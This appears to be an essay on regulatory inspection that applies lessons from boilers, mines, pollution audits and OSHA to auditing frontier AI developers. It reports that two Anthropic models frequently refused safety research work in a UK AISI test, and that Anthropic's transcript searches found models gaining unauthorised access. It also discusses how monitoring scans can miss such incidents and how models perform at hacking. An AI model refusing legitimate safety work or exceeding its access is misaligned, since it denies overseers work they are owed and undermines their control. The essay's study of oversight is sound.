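Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made this software much more powerful during development and let it act on data from a single sensor. The FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not know how powerful it had become. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived them.

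The authorised engineers did not fill the gap. A congressional investigation found several cases in which they had failed to pass important safety information to the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the investigators obtained, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they perceived undue pressure. Boeing had chosen them, paid them and controlled their careers, so an engineer who held up a certificate was delaying their own employer's most important product.

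Delegation has a better record than these crashes suggest. The FAA relied on manufacturers' engineers for decades while American airline travel became very safe, and the engineers who designed a system often understand it better than any official. Congress therefore kept the arrangement in a reform law of December 2020, but gave the FAA a say in which employees receive this authority and made it an offence for managers to interfere with them. An inspectorate can delegate routine approvals on those terms, but it should keep approval of anything new or recently changed whose failure could kill people. At Boeing, that would have included the software.

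### The White House Accord

Private auditors are about to get a larger part in AI. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The commitments had no dates until December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out what each company then agreed to do:

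| What each company will do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is complying | January 2027 |

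Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, as plants did in Gujarat before the reform. It hires the auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to apply, and those standards will be the company's own. The auditor has no deadline for finishing. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House has been considering whether to give the accord legal force. If it does, these would be the points to settle.

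Some auditors are unhappy with the terms too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the question is still fair. Gujarat addressed it by using back-checks.

Deciding what an AI auditor would measure is a harder problem. In Gujarat the limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent technicians with the same equipment should have got similar readings. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI developers puts "the cart before the horse", because the companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Developers do publish scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but outsiders struggle to tell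 whether training has made a model safer or merely better at the tests.

This objection is strongest for the gravest risk, that people lose control of an AI system, and weaker for the ordinary safeguards around a model. An auditor can find out whether a developer monitors its training runs, or whether a test environment is connected to the internet, much as a boiler inspector could find out whether there was a brick on the safety valve. Until better measures exist, auditors could usefully concentrate on facts like these.

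### What METR could not confirm

The nonprofit METR has already tried something close to an audit of a frontier developer. It has reviewed parts of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR (2026) found in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and published an updated review that anticipated the changes. A reviewer without legal power can therefore get a developer to correct its argument, at least if the developer cares what the reviewer thinks.

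Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, shows what such a reviewer has to work with. Its section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight main claims. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment undetected by Anthropic is "very unlikely". An auditor cannot measure this directly, so it has to judge whether the evidence would have looked any different if the claim were false.

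METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They could not confirm that the models were free of dangerous misalignment, and called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling it out. They were also not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

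The review was fairly light. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning but not the facts behind it. The internal version did include examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during its checks, which speaks well of Anthropic's conduct on that occasion. But when developers have such a veto, it is hard for readers of favourable reviews to tell whether any developer has used it, because vetoed reviews are not published.

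METR had much better access for its next assessment, which covered how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time it could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster, which is plausible, but outsiders can't check it.

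METR's accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but added that Anthropic's models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, points out that the public version of Anthropic's report put the acceleration at "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

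Both statements can be true, but they leave different impressions, and only someone who has read the private version could notice the difference. This is the strongest case for outside reviewers in AI. It is also a reason to give the inspectorate the unredacted review, since its officials would otherwise know no more than the public does.

### Four questions about any private audit

These cases differ mostly in who chooses the auditor, who pays, who re-checks the work and who can say stop.

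| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Who re-checks | Who can say stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British boilers, 1870 | Owner | Owner | Nobody | Nobody |
| Gujarat before the reform | Plant | Plant | Hardly anyone | Pollution Control Board |
| Gujarat after the reform | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Independent colleges, for 20% of readings | Pollution Control Board |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing | About 45 FAA staff | FAA |
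| White House Accord | Developer | Developer | Nobody named | Nobody outside the developer |

The inspectorate should assign the auditor, or at least be able to reject the firm's choice. Yearly random assignment would work poorly for AI, because few auditors are competent and each would need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when getting to know a client takes a lot of work. A three-year term might be reasonable, provided the developer can neither end it early nor decide whether to renew it.

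Developers can pay for audits as long as the money passes through a fund they do not control. The fee has to cover the full cost of a proper examination. If examining a frontier model properly costs $2 million and the fund pays $1 million, the auditor will leave out half the tests or cut costs some other way.

An inspectorate should spend its own experts' time re-checking private audits. With only six developers, Gujarat's method of re-checking one audit in five would leave most developers unchecked in any given year. It would be better to repeat a random sample of tests from every audit. Officials can do this only if auditors keep full records and the developer keeps the version of the model that the auditors tested.

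An auditor's unfavorable report has to reach someone who can act on it. American boiler codes required a certificate to operate, so an inspector could keep a boiler out of use by refusing one. The same rule for AI would give a private auditor great power over a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the company would have a strong reason to pressure the auditor. It therefore seems safer for the auditor to report and a public body to decide, as in Gujarat. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills in Congress would both divide the work this way.

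Insurers can do some of the inspection where losses are frequent and a policy can cover them. When boilers exploded about once a week, an insurer could learn from experience which ones were dangerous and charge more to cover them. There is no such record for catastrophes caused by AI, and the loss might be far larger than any policy. An insurer whose policy pays at most $100 million has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion. Insurers may still be good at inspecting for ordinary security failures, which would leave officials more time for the risks that nobody can insure.

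## How to choose which sites to inspect

Auditors and insurers can take over some of the checking, but an inspectorate still has to decide where to send its own staff. Britain's first coal mine inspectors might each make 200 visits a year, nearly all of them after an accident or a complaint. If the four inspectors had spread those visits evenly, they could have reached each of the country's about 2,000 pits once every two and a half years. Instead, a pit with bad air might never be inspected if nobody had yet complained. In 1850 some owners tidied up their pits because they expected an inspector under the new Act, then let conditions worsen again when none came.

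Paperwork and other duties took up much of the inspectors' remaining time. Blantyre Project's *Mines Regulation and Inspection* (2023) reproduces a later account of an inspector with one assistant and hundreds of mines, for whom inspection was "only one of his many duties." He also had to deal with registers, school certificates, wages, abandoned shafts, arbitrations and inquests.

Modern regulators also have few visits left to plan for themselves. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014) reports that routine visits made up only 35% of the Gujarat Pollution Control Board's inspections before an experiment there. Licence applications accounted for 30%, follow-ups for 24%, and complaints and other business for the rest. At that rate, an inspector who makes 200 visits a year can plan only 70 of them. An inspectorate should still respond to complaints and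 accidents, because they provide information it could not easily get otherwise. But it should work out how many visits remain after this work before deciding how to use them.

An inspectorate can choose sites at random, or it can target them by expected risk or by how much they are likely to improve after a visit.

### How many visits it takes to find a breach

Suppose that D of an industry's N sites are breaking a rule, and that inspectors visit n sites at random. Each offender escapes a visit with probability 1 − n/N, so all D of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. To bring that probability down to a chosen level β, the inspectorate has to visit about

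n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

With 1,000 sites and ten offenders, 259 visits give a 95% chance of catching at least one (β = 0.05). The formula assumes that a visit to an offender always reveals the breach. In practice an inspector may miss it, or may find it but not get enough evidence for a penalty, as Heyes (1994) points out. If a visit reveals the breach only half the time, the inspectorate needs twice as many visits.

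| Offenders among 1,000 sites | Visits needed if each one reveals the breach | Visits needed if half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 59 |
| 10 | 259 | 518 |
| 5 | 451 | 901 |
| 1 | 950 | More than one visit to every site |

Random sampling suits common faults. If a tenth of all mills have unfenced machinery, 30 thorough visits will almost certainly reveal an example and give a rough idea of how common the fault is. The inspectorate can then write to the whole industry about it.

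The sample also hardly has to grow with the industry if the share of offenders stays the same. If the 1,000 sites become 2,000 and the ten offenders become 20, the number of visits needed rises only from 259 to 278. With a million sites and 10,000 offenders, it is 300.

But finding one offender is a modest goal, since 259 visits would catch, on average, only between two and three of the ten. Sampling is also nearly useless against a single dangerous site, because the inspectorate would have to visit almost every site to be confident of including it. If a visit reveals the breach only half the time, even visiting all 1,000 sites gives just a 50% chance of finding it. Raising that chance above 95% would take five visits to each site, or 5,000 in all.

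The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the same logic to check that states have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. States declare what they hold, and inspectors count and measure items such as fuel rods and containers of uranium powder, as Nuclear Engineering International describes. The agency cannot measure everything, so it chooses a sample large enough to give a set probability of detecting a false declaration. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the agency's sample size formula approximates an exact one. For ten offenders among 1,000 sites, the exact formula gives 258 visits, only one fewer than the approximation.

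Safeguards inspectors calculate D from the amount a cheat would need to take. Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers, each with 5 kg of uranium-235, and the inspectors want to detect a loss of 75 kg, the amount that counts as significant for low-enriched uranium. A cheat could take that much by emptying 15 containers. Inspectors would have to check 181 containers to have a 95% chance of including one of the 15, but they could use scales. If the cheat instead took a tenth of the uranium from each of 150 containers, inspectors would have to check only 20, but with precise instruments. They can cover both cases by making many quick checks and a few careful ones. A factory inspectorate could do something similar by visiting many sites briefly and examining a few thoroughly.

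### Inspecting past offenders more often

Inspectors can also choose sites using what they learned on earlier visits, which a purely random plan doesn't use. In *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, Harrington (1988) proposed this as a way to get more compliance when fines are low and inspectors few. The inspectorate divides firms into two groups and inspects one much more often. A firm caught breaking the rules goes into the frequently inspected group. If it then passes an inspection, it has a chance of returning to the other group.

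Suppose an inspectorate can make 100 inspections a year at 1,000 sites. If it treats all sites alike, each has a 10% chance of a visit. If it puts 100 past offenders in a separate group, it can inspect 55 of them (55%) and still inspect 45 of the other 900 sites (5%).

If the fine is £10,000 and every visit reveals the breach, a site under equal treatment expects to pay £1,000 a year for breaking the rule. A site that saves £2,000 by breaking it will carry on. In the bad group the expected fine is £5,500, so the same site complies. It has a second reason to comply, because passing an inspection may get it back into the good group. With this extra incentive, which economists call leverage, a site in the bad group may comply even when complying costs more than the expected fine.

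Under this scheme, the site that saves £2,000 by breaking the rule goes back to breaking it as soon as it returns to the good group, where the expected fine is only £500. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) call this ironic in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. Only sites that save less than £500 always comply, and those for which compliance is very expensive never do.

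Whether the split helps therefore depends on how much a site saves by committing the breach. If each site saves £2,000, none comply under equal treatment, while the split gets the 100 sites in the bad group to comply. If each saves £800, all 1,000 comply under equal treatment, but under the split the 900 sites in the good group find it cheaper to cheat. Harrington's scheme is for cases where fines are too low for equal treatment to work. These calculations leave out the nuisance of frequent inspections, which would give sites in the good group a further reason to comply.

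Cason and Gangadharan tested the scheme on 114 students at Purdue University. Each student made 61 choices between complying at a cost and risking a fine. The chance of an inspection was 20% in the good group and 50% in the bad one. In one version, complying cost 200 experimental dollars while the expected fine in the bad group was only 150, but a student there who passed an inspection had a 90% chance of moving back to the good group. The model predicts that everyone in the bad group will comply and everyone in the good group will cheat, but 63% complied in the bad group and 11% in the good one. Violations rose when compliance cost more and when the chance of returning to the good group fell to 10%, though less sharply than the model predicts.

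Evidence from real firms is more limited. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of American pulp and paper mills, which found that regulators inspected mills more often for one or two quarters after a violation. They also cite a Canadian study of petroleum storage, in which inspections only slightly deterred later violations.

Economists have also questioned the theory. Raymond (1999), in a reply also called *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that the result may not hold when firms' costs differ and the regulator does not know them, as is usual. *Regulatory dealing* suggests another reason firms comply when the expected penalty is small: the regulator may tolerate some breaches in return for better compliance elsewhere. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found that an inspectorate could get the same compliance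 from fewer inspections if it moved firms into the bad group at random and let them out only after they passed an inspection.

All these versions give a firm some way out of the bad group, and a real inspectorate should too. Inspectors sometimes put a firm there by mistake, so if firms could never leave, every firm would eventually end up in the group and the inspectorate would again treat them all alike.

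### OSHA's lottery

OSHA has used injury rates to choose which workplaces to inspect, and a shortage of inspectors turned one of its programmes into an experiment. From 1999 to 2014, its Site-Specific Targeting programme used an annual survey of 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries. OSHA put the 3,500 or so with the highest injury rates on a primary list and about 7,000 more on a secondary one. Workplaces on the primary list averaged 12.8 injuries leading to time off, restricted duties or a transfer per 100 full-time workers, compared with 2.3 for all private employers.

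Many of OSHA's 81 area offices could not visit every workplace on their lists. Each office estimated how many it could inspect, and software picked that many at random. According to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), OSHA used this lottery because it had too few resources, but the lottery also let researchers compare the selected workplaces with similar ones that were not selected.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) made that comparison for the lists from 2001 to 2010. It found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those that keep someone off work) over five years, a fall of 9%. The result is close to that of an earlier trial in California.

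The researchers adjusted the raw data to reach this figure. By the fourth year after the lottery, inspectors had visited 78% of the workplaces it had picked, but also 28% of the others, mostly because those had come up in later years. The raw difference was therefore smaller, at about 3.5%. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, published by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study, reports a more cautious estimate that the researchers had specified in advance. This was a 3% fall over four years, or 0.8 serious injuries prevented per inspection, and it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arnold Ventures calls this highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence. It also notes that the estimate is conservative, because it does not adjust for inspections of workplaces the lottery had not picked.

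The inspections look worthwhile even on the lower figure. Each cost OSHA about $3,400, and Johnson and colleagues estimate that a serious injury costs employers, workers and the rest of society about $53,500. Preventing 0.8 injuries is therefore worth about $43,000, and preventing 2.4 about $128,000. This comparison leaves out what employers spent on removing hazards.

The inspections helped the workplaces that inspectors visited, but the threat of a visit seems to have had no effect. Workplaces just above the cutoff for an inspection list were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. Yet among workplaces that were not inspected, those just above the cutoff had no fewer injuries the following year. This may be because they did not know about the extra risk, since OSHA did not tell workplaces that they were on a list until an inspector arrived. The cutoffs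 also changed from year to year and depended on injury rates from two years earlier. Firms cannot respond to a risk they don't know about, so an inspectorate that wants its targeting to deter them has to tell them about it.

### Predicting where a visit will do most good

Johnson and colleagues also estimated how many injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of inspections if it had chosen workplaces differently. They trained one machine-learning model to predict how many serious injuries a workplace would have without an inspection, and another to estimate how many an inspection would prevent. The models used the workplace's size, industry, injury history, past inspections and complaints, and how promptly it paid its bills. The researchers trained the models on half of the lottery sample and tested them on the other half, and repeated this 250 times with different halves.

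OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did by choosing the workplaces where an inspection was expected to prevent the most. Choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. Either method would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade. Models trained on the lists from 2001 to 2006 did about as well when applied to those from 2007 to 2010, so these gains do not depend on hindsight.

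OSHA's own rule had two weaknesses. It relied on injury rates from two years earlier, and a bad year may be partly bad luck. It also ranked workplaces by their injury rate, whereas the models predicted the number of injuries. Suppose a workshop with 50 workers has 12 injuries a year per 100 workers, and a factory with 1,000 workers has six per 100. The workshop has the higher rate, but it has six injuries a year and the factory has 60. An inspection that prevents 9% of injuries would prevent about half an injury a year at the workshop and more than five at the factory.

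For most inspectorates, the model that predicts injuries is the better one to start with. It gives up little of the gain and needs only ordinary records, while the other model needs thousands of randomly assigned inspections. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel acknowledge that it can be hard to explain to a firm why either model selected it for inspection. OSHA's inspectors could simply tell an employer that its injury rate was high.

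### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

The Gujarat experiment tested the effect of adding many random inspections to those a regulator already chooses. It ran from mid-2009 to mid-2011 at 960 plants with high pollution potential, alongside the trial of reformed auditing. The regulator inspected half the plants as before. It guaranteed the other half at least one inspection a year, with a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. New teams, each pairing a recently retired scientist with a serving engineer, received a random list of plants every morning.

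| | Usual inspections | Extra random inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections per plant per year | 1.40 | 3.24 |
| Plants found at more than 5 times a pollution limit in the first year | 33 | 35 |
| Plants found at more than 10 times a limit in the first year | 12 | 10 |
| Pollution readings within the limit at the end | 61% | about 65% |

Inspections and citations for breaking the limits both more than doubled. But compliance rose by only about four percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.087), and average pollution did not fall significantly. The readings in the last row came from a survey by independent teams, so they do not depend on what the Board's inspectors reported.

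The extra visits found many more plants slightly over the limit but no more of the worst polluters. The Board apparently already knew which plants those were. According to the published version of the study (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), half the plants ordinarily received fewer than one inspection a year, while those the Board expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The researchers modeled the Board's choices and simulated other ways of allocating visits. In the simulation, inspections that the Board chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

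The threefold figure depends on that model, since the study included no trial comparing chosen visits with random ones. The result also reflects the Board's leniency towards plants only slightly over the limit, the offenders that random visits tended to find. Random inspections might look better under a regulator that fined every breach. Plants also failed to notice much of the change. Those with extra inspections remembered only 0.71 more visits in 2010 than the others did, less than half of the real increase.

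The Gujarat and OSHA results are compatible, even though random inspections did little in Gujarat and prevented injuries in America. OSHA chose at random from workplaces it had already selected for high injury rates, so its inspections were partly targeted, while the Gujarat teams chose from a much broader group. Both studies suggest that sites differ so much that choosing well can matter more than making extra visits. Neither shows whether an experienced official chooses better than a computer, because the Gujarat study compared officials with a lottery and the OSHA study compared computer models with a crude rule. Duflo and colleagues also found that the Board had poor information about pollution, so its officials probably could have chosen better with more data.

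### Why some visits should stay random

Even if targeting works much better than random selection, an inspectorate that abandoned random visits altogether would gradually lose the ability to tell whether its targeting was right. Suppose that inspectors believe foundries are the most dangerous sites and visit nothing else. All the breaches they find will be in foundries, and their records will appear to confirm the belief. A computer model trained on those records will also rate foundries as the most dangerous. Johnson and colleagues could measure the value of better targeting only because OSHA had picked some workplaces at random.

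Targeting also depends on information that firms may have falsified. In work for the Center for Progressive Reform, Finkel found that OSHA's reliance on injury rates sent inspectors to firms that complied fully despite high rates. OSHA also missed dangerous firms whose rates were low because they reported inaccurately or because their hazards had not yet hurt anyone badly.

Johnson and colleagues looked for signs that employers were adjusting their figures to stay off the lists. If they were, an unusual number of workplaces should have reported rates just below the cutoffs, but the researchers found no such cluster. This suggests that firms near a cutoff were not making small adjustments. It is weaker evidence about firms that routinely hide most of their injuries, because their reported rates would be far below the cutoff. OSHA partly guarded against this by adding some workplaces to the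 list each year because they had reported very low rates or had not answered the survey.

Random visits also give the inspectorate an unbiased estimate of how common breaches are. If 100 random visits find ten breaches, the true rate across the industry is probably between about 4% and 16%. If those visits were targeted instead, the inspectorate would learn almost nothing about the sites it had left out.

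An inspectorate with 100 visits a year might reserve 20 for sites chosen at random. Twenty visits are too few to measure the breach rate in one year, but after five years the inspectorate would have made 100 random visits. If targeted visits prevent twice as much harm as random ones, making 20 of the 100 random would reduce the harm prevented by a tenth (80 × 2 + 20 × 1 = 180, instead of 200). That loss seems worth accepting to find out whether the other 80 visits are going to the right places.

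### Surprise and predictable schedules

A well-chosen visit can still fail if the firm knows when to expect it. In 1913 an MP asked whether mines inspectors should tell the workmen's representative before responding to a complaint. The Home Secretary, Reginald McKenna, replied that inspectors had instructions not to give notice if it would defeat the purpose of the visit, and that such visits should as a rule be a surprise (Hansard, 1913). The workmen had a reasonable case for notice, since they wanted to accompany the inspector and point out the danger, but an inspector can usually arrange that on arrival.

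A fixed timetable can give a firm as much warning as announcing the visit. If an inspector visits every site exactly once every two years, a manager who has just had a visit knows that nobody will come for two years. The inspectorate can prevent this by choosing sites at random every month, giving each a 1 in 24 chance. It makes the same number of visits on average, but a site inspected yesterday still has a 40% chance of another visit within a year.

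The drawback is that some sites will, by chance, go a long time without a visit. About 13% would go four years. An inspectorate can set a maximum interval for dangerous sites, although a firm nearing that limit will know a visit is due.

OSHA's programme had a weakness of this kind because it left out workplaces that had received a comprehensive inspection in the previous two years or, from 2009, the previous three. This spread the visits over more workplaces, but an employer who knew the rule could relax after an inspection, at least until someone complained or was badly hurt.

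Laboratory research on tax suggests a partial remedy, which is to check the earlier records of anyone caught cheating. Cason and Gangadharan describe an experiment that compared this with checking the person's returns for the next two periods. Checking earlier returns produced more compliance. A person who faced only future checks could cheat until caught and then be honest for two periods, but nobody could go back and correct an old return. Cason and Gangadharan point out that this method rarely works for pollution, because an inspector cannot measure past emissions. It can work wherever firms keep records that they cannot easily alter.

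An inspectorate can publish its general method without making its visits predictable. It should tell firms that a breach, a high injury rate or a false report makes an inspection more likely, because that risk can deter them only if they know about it. It should keep the inspection dates and the lottery's picks secret.

### Choosing what to inspect at an AI developer

An AI inspectorate hardly needs a lottery to choose between companies. Suppose there are eight frontier developers and four officials spend two weeks at each every quarter. That would give 100% coverage by company and take 256 person-weeks a year, or about six full-time staff. Even CAISI could afford this on its present budget, though the developers would have to agree to the visits.

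But no small body can examine everything inside those companies. On the assumptions used earlier, checking 48 releases a year in four areas of risk would take 192 examinations, and the EU AI Office's safety staff could manage 114. If 12 of the releases were major new models, the office could use 48 examinations to cover those in every area and the other 66 on the 36 smaller updates. If it chose these 66 by lot, each smaller update would have a 46% chance of being examined in any given area. Drawing the lots after the developer had finished its own tests would give the developer a reason to test every update properly in every area.

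The office would have to use judgement to decide which releases count as major. Johnson and colleagues could train their models on thousands of workplaces with years of injury records, but there are only a handful of frontier developers and very few recorded accidents. Officials in Gujarat found the worst polluters despite poor information, which is somewhat encouraging. However, they had visited those plants many times, and a new AI model may be dangerous in a way no earlier model was. The office should therefore be quick to treat a release as major if the model has gained new abilities or the developer has changed its safeguards.

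The inspectorate could adapt Harrington's scheme to check the claims in developers' safety reports. It might check 20 randomly chosen claims from a developer with a clean record and 60 from one it had caught making a false statement, returning to 20 after two clean reports. If 2% of claims were false, checking 60 instead of 20 would raise the chance of catching at least one false claim from 33% to 70%. After finding a false claim, officials could also recheck the developer's earlier reports against its stored test logs, as the tax auditors did with past returns, so exaggerating this year would also risk exposing any false claims from previous years.

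Records are by far the largest category, but officials can check a random sample of about 150 by hand. If 2% of a developer's test runs lack proper monitoring, a sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the developer has made ten thousand runs or hundreds of millions.

Rare incidents are much harder to find by random sampling. Anthropic's first search covered 141,000 transcripts and found three cases of unauthorised access. An inspector reading those transcripts at random would have had to read about 89,000 for a 95% chance of seeing even one of the cases. Using software to pick out the relevant transcripts is more practical, and Anthropic did this in a later search of a far larger set.

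An inspectorate could ask for a similar scan, but it would need to check what the software had discarded. If officials read 300 of the discarded transcripts at random and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of those discarded contained an incident. But in Anthropic's case, 1% would still be more than four million transcripts. Officials would learn more by planting known incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the scan finds.

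Inspectors also need to know that the developer has given them a complete list to search. Anthropic missed its fourth incident because its first search left out a set of transcripts, and no sample of the remaining transcripts could have revealed the incident. The Act of 1844 addressed the same problem by requiring every new mill to register with the inspectors. An AI inspectorate could require developers to register each training run and major test before it starts, then compare the register with the developers' bills for computing power.

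## How a small team examines an AI developer

UK AISI and CAISI get access to American frontier models by agreement with the developers, often to test them before public release. These pre-deployment tests cover the model but very little of the company that built it.

### From the agreement to the report

CAISI announced three agreements in May 2026, bringing its total to five. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the first two in 2024, according to the Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* (2026). The agreements also cover testing after release, and NIST says they allow work in classified settings. By May 2026 the centre had done 40-odd evaluations, roughly two a month since the first agreements.

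An agreement does not guarantee access. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request covered models the companies launched on 22 September, which the institute would normally have tested first. Access returned after 17 days, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

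What testers need from the developer depends on what they want to measure. They need a model's safeguards turned off to measure what it could do if misused. Measuring how well the safeguards work requires leaving them on, preferably with some account of their design. To investigate a model's motives, testers need its full written reasoning, not a summary. The defence think tank RUSI (2026) consulted 39 experts on such arrangements. It found that access varies enormously between countries, companies and individual agreements, and that there is no common framework, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

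The launch date usually limits how long testers have. The American review created in June lasts 30 days. A single set of tests can take much less. UK AISI made 122 test runs on seven models in four days in July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. But a full examination covers several risks, and several models can launch at once. Anthropic and OpenAI released three between them on 22 September. If each model needs four people for a month in each of four risk areas, as assumed earlier, testing all three within 30 days would take 48 people, while CAISI's budget would pay for 28 at most.

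The team therefore has to choose which risks to test. NIST tells CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and to look for back doors in foreign models. UK AISI covers more ground, including persuasion and whether models follow their instructions. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two Anthropic models, one of them not yet released, frequently refused the safety work, which a test that scored only sabotage would have missed.

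The team then runs the tests. In each run, a model gets a task and some tools, such as a command line, and works on its own until it succeeds, gives up or exhausts its budget. Software scores the result and keeps a transcript of what the model wrote and did. Testers usually report the share of runs that succeeded, but they also have to read transcripts, because a model can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as refusing the task or being given a broken tool.

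The team tells the developer what it found, ideally while there is still time to fix any problems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI's pre-deployment tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. The public sees much less. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted only two detailed published evaluations, although the institute had made 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models, which it did not name. The institute has since published results for several named models. Most of the recent model assessments on NIST's list of CAISI's work cover Chinese models that anyone can download, so the centre can test them without permission.

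### A test of Mythos Preview

One of those published results concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners in April 2026 because of its skill at hacking. UK AISI tested it on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to find hidden data. The institute also tested it on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model must carry out a long attack in which each step depends on the one before.

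HEAL Security's *UK gov's Mythos AI tests help separate cybersecurity threat from hype* reports that Mythos Preview was not very different from other recent frontier models on individual challenges but was significantly better at multi-step attacks. Both results can hold because small gains in reliability multiply over a long task. If an attack has 30 steps, a model that completes each step 90% of the time will finish the whole attack in about 4% of runs (0.9³⁰), while a model that completes each step 97% of the time will finish in about 40%. An inspectorate that tested only single steps would see a modest improvement and miss the roughly tenfold increase in completed attacks.

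The result also depended on the budget. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model could use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and was still improving at that limit, so its score is a minimum. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that UK AISI returned to this problem in July, warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A small body that saves money by stopping tests early may declare a dangerous model harmless.

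The attacks were also easier than they would be in reality, because the ranges had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The test therefore does not show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-protected company. UK AISI concluded that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete a range from start to finish, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*.

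### Getting more from a few people

Sharing software saves the most labour. In 2024 UK AISI released Inspect, a free program that sets tasks, runs models on them and scores the results. Several other national institutes, including CAISI, use it, so they can run each other's tests. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release in late 2024. In July 2026 they found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was worse at hacking than the leading American models. Both also belong to a network of ten institutes that completed its first guide to good practice that month, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

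If ten institutes share a test that scores some answers wrongly, they can all get the same wrong result and each take the others' results as confirmation. Each institute should therefore have some tests of its own, which are also easier to keep out of developers' training data.

Automation allows a few people to make thousands of runs, but computing power costs money and somebody has to decide when to stop. For a simple success rate, a rough guide is

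runs needed = 3.84 × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

where p is the success rate and the margin is how far off the estimate may be, with 95% confidence. To measure a rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes 96 runs. A rate near 90% takes 35. UK AISI's free tool optstop applies this kind of reasoning by continuing where the result is uncertain and stopping where it is precise enough.

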